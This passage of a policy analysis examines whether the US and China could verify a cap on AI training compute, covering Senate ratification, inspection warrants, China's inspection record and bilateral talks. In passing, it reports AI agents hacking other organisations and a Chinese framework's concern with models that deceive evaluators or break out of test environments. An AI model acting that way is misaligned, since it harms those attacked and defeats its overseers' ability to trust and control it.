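AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans told AP-NORC in September that AI was developing too fast. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters in November's congressional elections. Neither figure measures support for foreign inspectors, and someone who wants slower AI development may still object to Chinese officials in a Texas data centre.

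The clearest support for verification comes from a few members of Congress. Representative Greg Casar wants an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China". Senator Bernie Sanders wants a treaty that pauses advanced AI and bans superintelligence. Seventeen senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. An agreement on testing standards could work without foreign inspectors, but Casar's treaty would be hard to verify without them.

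The pending bills would set domestic rules. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is still in committee, would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That threshold is ten times the MIRI cap. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and provides for independent verification organisations. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a third bill, with safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. Thresholds like those in the first two bills would give developers a legal reason to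 count their training computation, and a treaty could use those counts.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push in Congress for stricter controls on chip exports to China. It says the push gained strength from reports that American intelligence considered a former executive of Megaspeed, the company accused of diverting Nvidia chips, to be a Chinese asset. Lawmakers worried about Chinese spies in the chip trade are unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors at the sites where the chips are used.

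### Two-thirds of the Senate

The president negotiates a treaty, but can ratify it only if two-thirds of the senators present vote in favour. With all 100 present, that means 67 votes. From January Democrats will hold 56 seats, so a compute treaty would need at least 11 Republicans even if every Democrat supported it. Earlier votes suggest how hard that would be:

| Treaty | For | Against | Republicans in favour |
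|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 74 | 26 | 29 of 55 |
| Nuclear test ban, 1999 | 48 | 51 | 4 of 54 |
| New START, 2010 | 71 | 26 | 13 of 42 |
| Compute cap, if all 100 senators voted | at least 67 | at most 33 | at least 11 of 44 |

Eleven of 44 is a smaller share than voted for New START, and Democratic presidents submitted all three of these treaties to the Senate. Trump could probably persuade many Republicans to vote for a compute treaty if he submitted it. If a Democrat submitted one, the debate would probably focus on whether inspectors could catch China cheating, which Sacks says they could not.

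In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that technical analysis alone cannot settle how much verification is enough. People who expect a rival to cheat, or who see little value in an agreement, demand more certainty than others do. Domestic opponents can therefore keep raising the standard for "adequate" verification, even as the equipment improves.

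In the test-ban debate of October 1999, opponents argued that Russia or China could hide very small explosions, or muffle larger ones in underground cavities. The CIA had recently concluded that it could not monitor low-yield Russian tests precisely enough to be sure of compliance. Supporters replied that tests small enough to escape detection would have little military value. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether monitoring had to detect every test or only the important ones, and less about what the sensors could detect. Opponents also doubted that the United States could maintain its own warheads without testing, a concern that better sensors could not have resolved.

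Later research favoured the supporters on both points. North Korea's first test, in 2006, had a yield below one kiloton, and the test-ban network detected it. In 2012 the US National Academies concluded that a country trying to hide a test in most of the northern hemisphere would have to keep it below one kiloton to be reasonably confident of escaping the network, even if it set off the bomb in a cavity to muffle the blast. They also found that the United States could maintain its warheads without test explosions if it kept funding the necessary work. These findings have not been enough to bring the treaty back to a Senate vote, so nobody knows how many senators they would persuade.

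A compute cap gives opponents even more room to choose the standard for verification. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to Ronald Reagan, told senators that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side any benefit. If any run above 10²⁴ FLOP is significant, inspectors must find clusters as small as about 80 H100s, which could complete such a run in a year. If only a run the size of GPT-5's is significant, those 80 chips would need 65 years, and inspectors could concentrate on clusters of thousands. Inspections focused on these larger clusters might meet the second standard but would fail the first. Supporters should therefore agree with undecided senators on what counts as a significant violation before negotiators produce a text.

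The United States could also avoid the two-thirds vote by approving the agreement through a joint resolution, as Congress did with the 1972 agreement on missile launchers. A joint resolution needs a majority in each chamber and the president's signature, but ending Senate debate on it takes 60 votes. A compute agreement would therefore need four Republican senators instead of eleven. Many senators would object to losing their role in such an important treaty. A later president could withdraw from either kind of agreement, as Trump did from the INF Treaty.

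### Entering private data centres

A ratified treaty would not by itself settle how inspectors enter a company's building. The US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that government safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses them entry. To get one, they do not need evidence of a particular violation if they chose the business under a neutral plan.

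Congress set rules for inspecting chemical plants in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The government first asks the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government seeks an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant because the site falls under the treaty's ordinary inspection plan. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause to believe there is evidence of a crime at the site.

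The first rule would suit declared data centres, because a judge would only have to see that the site was on the register and due for a visit. The second could block the search for undeclared clusters. If China named a warehouse in Ohio on the basis of intelligence it would not share, an American judge would struggle to find probable cause, and the 24 hours that the MIRI agreement allows might pass without a warrant. Congress could instead authorise administrative warrants for any building that met fixed criteria, such as a steady electrical load above one megawatt and no declared use that explained it. Courts would have to decide whether such warrants were enough when a violation could also lead to prison.

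The 1998 law also protects trade secrets. Unless the convention requires it, inspectors may not examine financial, pricing, personnel or research data. Samples taken in the United States may not go to foreign laboratories. If inspectors leak a company's confidential information, the company can sue the US government for damages.

A compute law could copy the rule on samples, since the three-cluster design for repeating calculations keeps the data in the host's building. But a general ban on examining research data would cover training code, which inspectors may need to tell training from inference. Liability could also be very expensive, because a leaked training method might be worth billions of dollars to its developer.

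The most damaging provision lets the President refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States", a right the Chemical Weapons Convention does not give its members. The President would have little reason to refuse inspections at most chemical plants, but would often have reason to do so at data centres. Leicht and Singer describe American AI companies as central collaborators in national security, and one commercial site can serve banks, the Pentagon and an intelligence agency at once.

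If the American share of AI chips is also about 54%, the country has roughly 11 million H100-equivalents. If the President could refuse inspection of 1% of them, about 110,000 would be exempt, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under seven hours. China would claim the same right to refuse inspection of its own sites. A compute law should therefore let the President keep inspectors from seeing classified work, but not from checking how many chips that work uses or how they are connected.

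Passing such a law also takes time. The Senate approved the chemical treaty in April 1997, Congress passed the implementing law 18 months later, and inspectors did not visit an American commercial plant until May 2000. A compute treaty should not take effect until the implementing law is ready, or China would have to admit inspectors while American companies could still turn them away.

### Why Washington might still agree

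An accident could change the politics of inspection, but the response would depend on where it happened. When American companies' AI agents hacked other organisations this year, lawmakers mostly proposed domestic rules, because Congress can regulate those companies without a treaty. A comparable attack by a Chinese system would give Washington a stronger reason to want inspectors in China, but the president would also have to conclude that export controls and cyber defences were not enough.

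The United States could also want inspections for what they would reveal about China's chips. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, though none had shipped by then. If these chips arrive, American officials will have limited means of checking who uses them. Inspectors in Chinese data centres could count them and look for smuggled ones. This would be worthwhile only if China declared its chips honestly and Congress valued the knowledge gained more than protecting the secrets Chinese inspectors might learn in return.

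A cap on training would leave some of America's advantage intact, because American companies could still use their much larger stock of chips to run AI models for customers around the world. A government that expected China to catch up in training anyway might find this attractive. But it would need a treaty that did not limit inference, which some supporters of a cap would resist, and it would have to give up Trump's aim of staying ahead in the most advanced models.

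The AI companies may have the most influence. The main American chemical industry association helped shape the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and then lobbied the Senate to approve it, which made it easier for Republicans to vote yes. Anthropic and OpenAI have a similar interest in binding their competitors, including Chinese ones, but they would have to tell senators that they would accept foreign inspectors in their own buildings. Embedded evaluators could make it easier for the companies to give that assurance. If evaluators worked inside American companies for a year without a serious leak, senators would have some evidence about the risk to trade secrets, though not about how an inspector employed by Beijing would behave.

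## Whether China would accept inspection

China's government says that humans must keep control of AI, and its safety guidance now warns that they might lose it. There is no public sign that it has offered to limit training or admit foreign inspectors. It also suspects that American proposals for restraint are meant to keep China behind.

### What Chinese officials say about limits

When American AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that threat narratives and confrontation would only disrupt global governance, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. A China Daily editorial, quoted in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, was blunter and called the proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The next day, Guo urged countries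 to "promptly strengthen safeguards" against AI getting out of control and said the United Nations should play the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

These replies reject the American case for a slowdown but do not rule out every limit. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the ministry had responded to the framing and taken no position on any particular way of pacing development.

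The same week, the national standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that the speed and direction of progress may exceed what humans can predict and control. According to Zhao, the framework also covers models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. Supporters of a cap worry about much the same dangers. But the framework puts innovation and development first, and it is only guidance.

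China's binding rules let regulators inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public. Chinese developers are therefore used to scrutiny, but only from their own government. To enforce a cap, Beijing would also need to monitor unreleased models.

Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. That difference could decide whether a government thinks a treaty is worth the secrets it might lose to inspectors. In the earlier example of a race worth 100 to the winner and −100 to the loser, a country with a 40% chance of winning expected −20. It would accept a cap worth 3 even if it lost 5 in secrets to inspectors, because the total of −2 is better than −20. If the same country thought winning was worth only 5 and losing −5, it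 would expect −1 without a treaty and would refuse the inspectors, because −2 is worse than −1. Scott Kennedy, an expert on China's economy, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese believe there are "multiple races", mostly to apply AI throughout the economy. A government with that view has less reason to accept inspectors in return for a cap.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main institutional project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. China's foreign ministry says representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*). The Standard reported 37 members by November.

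Xi welcomed the new organisation by promising that, over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes, open AI application centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. The ministry wants WAICO's members to coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards, but it mentions neither inspectors nor limits on training AI models.

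WAICO could still help a compute treaty. Malaysia is a member, and Epoch AI's comparison of trade records suggests that many servers reach China from there. If Beijing supported a cap, it could use the organisation to bring countries like Malaysia into a chip register. But Washington would hardly trust an inspectorate that China had founded and hosted. A new agency linked to the UN would fit China's stated position better, though China could then veto any penalty in the Security Council.

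### The fear of a trap

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". This suspicion is much older than AI. In 1963 China denounced the partial nuclear test ban as a fraud, and it tested its first bomb the following year. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power. It carried out its last nuclear test in July 1996 and signed the comprehensive test ban that September. If China treats AI the same way, it will accept a cap only after its developers have trained the models they want.

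American export controls strengthen this suspicion. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in foreign data centres. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. When Amodei called for a slower pace, he also called for continuing to block chip sales to China. To Beijing, that combination looks like a limit on Chinese AI justified on safety grounds.

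The export controls also give China a reason to fear a chip count. An accurate register would show Washington how well its restrictions were working, and the serial numbers could help American officials trace smuggled chips to their sellers. A treaty could forbid members to use inspection reports for export enforcement. That would stop prosecutors from citing the reports in court, but officials who had read them could still use what they learned to decide where to investigate.

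### Freezing an unequal position

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would apply equally to new training runs in both countries, but American companies would keep the models they already have. Training GPT-5 took an estimated 66 times that much computation. If Chinese developers had no model of similar strength when the treaty took effect, they could not legally train one until algorithms became 66 times as efficient. That would take almost four years if efficiency tripled each year, or about ten years if it grew by half each year. But members would also lower the cap to offset these gains, so Chinese developers might never catch up.

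But without a cap, China's gap with the United States could widen. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, against an estimated 11 million in the United States. Under a cap, a country's total stock would hardly matter for training, because both countries could complete the largest legal training run within hours. The United States would keep its advantage in inference.

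Whether the freeze hurts China therefore depends on what would happen without it. Daniel Remler, who took part in AI talks for the Biden administration, told the Los Angeles Times that some leaders of Chinese laboratories think they may never catch up with their American competitors. If they are right, the freeze would help China. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. A government that expects to catch up in a few years would want to delay the freeze until then.

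### Secrecy and audits

Secrecy would be a problem even if the terms were equal. A Chinese data centre may serve the armed forces or the state's surveillance and censorship systems. War on the Rocks notes that Beijing judges AI's risks partly by how they affect the Communist Party's security, so Beijing might regard job records from those systems as more sensitive than a company's training methods. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. China's leaders could change this law much more easily than an American president could win 67 Senate votes for a treaty.

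China has accepted American inspections in one sensitive area, company audits. US law requires an American regulator to inspect the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges. For more than a decade, Beijing restricted access to the auditors' records on Chinese companies, partly because they might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and more than 30 American staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining audit files. The regulator chose which firms and files to review and concluded that it had received complete access.

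Two weeks before that agreement, five large state-owned companies, including the oil producer PetroChina, had announced that they would leave the New York exchange. Beijing may have wanted to keep their files from the Americans. A compute cap could not allow a similar exit, because a data centre that withdrew from inspection could train a forbidden model. But the case shows that Beijing will let American officials read sensitive records when the consequences of refusing are serious enough.

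### Whether inspectors could be independent

China has had bad experiences with American accusations. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it but eventually let Saudi officials, with American advisers, search the ship in a Saudi port. They found no such chemicals, and Washington refused to apologise. A challenge inspection of a Chinese data centre could also end with nothing found and no apology, since many of the buildings that satellite analysts flag will be ordinary ones. A treaty could make such inspections easier for China to accept by requiring the accuser to pay for a fruitless search and inspectors to publish the negative result.

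China has also sometimes resisted international inspectors. In July 2021 it rejected a World Health Organization plan for a second study of the origins of Covid-19, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. In 2018 it voted against letting the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. China seems more comfortable with inspectors checking a declared fact than deciding who is to blame. Under a compute cap, it would probably accept inspectors' count of its chips more readily than a finding that it had broken the treaty.

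American measuring equipment would face similar distrust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips allow hidden access. Chips that report on their own activity under a treaty would raise the same suspicion, so China has good reason to prefer sensors that its own engineers can take apart.

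### What China has opened and what it has kept closed

China refuses nuclear transparency mainly because of its smaller arsenal. SIPRI estimated that it had about 600 warheads in January 2025, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,300 in the Russian one. An enemy that knew how many missiles China had and where they were might hope to destroy most of them before launch. In 2020 the Chinese diplomat Fu Cong said China would gladly join arms-control talks if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level. In 2024 Beijing suspended its nuclear talks with Washington because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

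China has accepted much more under the Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW teams have inspected its declared industrial plants and former weapons facilities hundreds of times. The convention also benefits China by requiring Japan to destroy the chemical weapons that its army abandoned there during the Second World War. In August and September 2026, the OPCW's director-general and diplomats from 12 countries visited three of the sites where this work is under way, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026*. China had invited them to see weapons that Japan left behind, so the visit is weaker evidence of openness than the routine inspections of Chinese plants.

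China has signed but not ratified the nuclear test-ban treaty, under which it hosts 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory. The first station received certification only in December 2016, twenty years after China signed. In return, China can see the data from other countries' stations. China was more cautious about on-site inspections. During the negotiations it opposed letting a simple majority of the treaty's council approve one, and negotiators raised the requirement from 26 votes to 30 of 51. China would probably ask for a similar threshold in a compute treaty, or for the consensus rule in the MIRI agreement, which gives it a veto.

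China has also accepted mutual inspection of military forces. In 1997 it agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit troops within 100 kilometres of their shared borders, exchange data and inspect one another. China's ceilings equalled the combined ceilings of the four former Soviet states. The zone left out most of China's territory, and relations with Moscow were improving.

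China has therefore tended to accept inspection when it had the same duties as other members and when the inspectors' findings did not endanger its main means of defence. A compute cap meets the first condition if American sites are equally open to inspection. On the second, inspecting a compute cap is riskier for China than inspecting chemical plants but less risky than inspecting missiles. A rival could not disarm China by knowing how many AI chips it has, but could use that knowledge to tighten export controls or, in a war, to choose targets. The danger would grow if China's armed forces came to depend on a few large data centres.

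### The talks since 2023

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The results since then are modest:

| Date | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva | An exchange of views, with no agreement |
| November 2024 | Lima | Humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | A decision to start a dialogue on AI between the governments |
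| September 2026 | Washington | The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | An understanding that humans must be involved in military decisions |

None of these results includes inspection or any other form of verification.

In Geneva, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, according to four attendees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. The agreement in Lima was easier to reach because it required neither country to give up a capability it wanted. Foreign observers also could not verify it from outside, because they cannot see what part software plays in a nuclear command post.

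Concern over powerful new American models helped revive the talks in 2026. Before Trump visited Beijing in May, alarm in both governments over Anthropic's Mythos model prompted officials to discuss an emergency channel. People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) confirms that the two leaders agreed on a dialogue, but accuses American institutions and politicians of later raising barriers to it.

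In its account of the September summit, Washington announced a named dialogue and a communication channel, while the Chinese text quoted in War on the Rocks says only that the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI". Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. Such reporting would also be useful for a cap, because a government must know what its companies are training before it can declare it to others.

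In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance with that understanding. Washington had promised another exchange in the new dialogue by November, but by the end of the month there was no public sign of a separate session after Shenzhen. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

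### What China could get in return

The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asking what safety cooperation would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to advanced computing. Any offer to China has to address that question.

The most obvious exchange is chips for inspection. Belfield has already proposed certificates that would make chip imports depend on a state's AI regulation. The United States could sell chips in batches and ship each batch only after inspectors had found the previous one where China had registered it. If each of the nearly 880,000 chips that Washington had approved for sale by May matched an H100, they would increase China's stock by more than two-fifths. But inspectors would also have to check Huawei's chips, because a cap has to cover those as well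 as imports.

Neither government seems eager to trade chips for inspections. Trump said after Shenzhen that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would not mind selling none, according to KJZZ. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it can buy under licence, because it is building its own supply (The Straits Times). China would probably want newer chips in return for opening its data centres. A verified cap would make selling them less dangerous, since China could not legally use them to train stronger models. But China would keep the chips if it left the treaty, and 100,000 H100s could match GPT-5's training run in 19 days.

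Washington could instead let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad under supervision. Inspectors would check the work in a third country, and the owner could cut off access after a violation. This would suit American security officials better than selling chips, but it would not open data centres inside China to inspectors. Lee says each country wants to prevent the other from controlling a technological chokepoint, and rented chips would give Washington that control. The offer would also conflict with the new American limits on remote access and with Trump's statement that he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

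Equal ceilings would address China's complaint about unequal treatment, but their effects depend heavily on what they limit. If both countries could own only as many chips as China has now, the United States would have to give up about 9 million of its 11 million H100-equivalents. This resembles Fu Cong's nuclear demand, and no American government is likely to accept it. An equal limit on each training run, as in the MIRI agreement, would be much less demanding for the United States but would leave the gap between the two countries' existing models in place.

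A treaty could close that gap by allowing China a few supervised runs above the cap, up to the size of the largest American model when the treaty took effect. American inspectors would watch each run to confirm that it stopped at the agreed total. This would give China formal equality and put American inspectors inside its most advanced projects. But the United States would be helping its rival catch up, and Trump opposes sharing the American lead. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in earlier negotiations in which Beijing claimed to be behind and won concessions, so American negotiators would probably suspect China of exaggerating its weakness. Supporters of a low cap would also object to allowing new models that they consider dangerous.

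A more temporary exchange could follow the model of the current trade truce, in which the two countries have suspended some measures against each other for fixed periods. China, for example, suspended a ban on exporting gallium and germanium, metals used in electronics, to the United States. Washington could likewise suspend particular chip controls for as long as inspections continued. Each side could respond quickly if the other stopped cooperating. But a quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan could then end the inspections, as disputes over Ukraine helped end inspections between Washington and Moscow.

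A trial would require much less. Each country could open one commercial data centre with the same number of chips to a joint team for a few weeks, after removing any military work. The host would reveal few secrets, and the burden would be equal. China could present the trial as cooperation between equals, and Trump could call it one of his joint guardrails. American and Chinese engineers would have to agree on how to count chips, which logs to read and what to write in a shared report, though the trial would not show that China had no other clusters.
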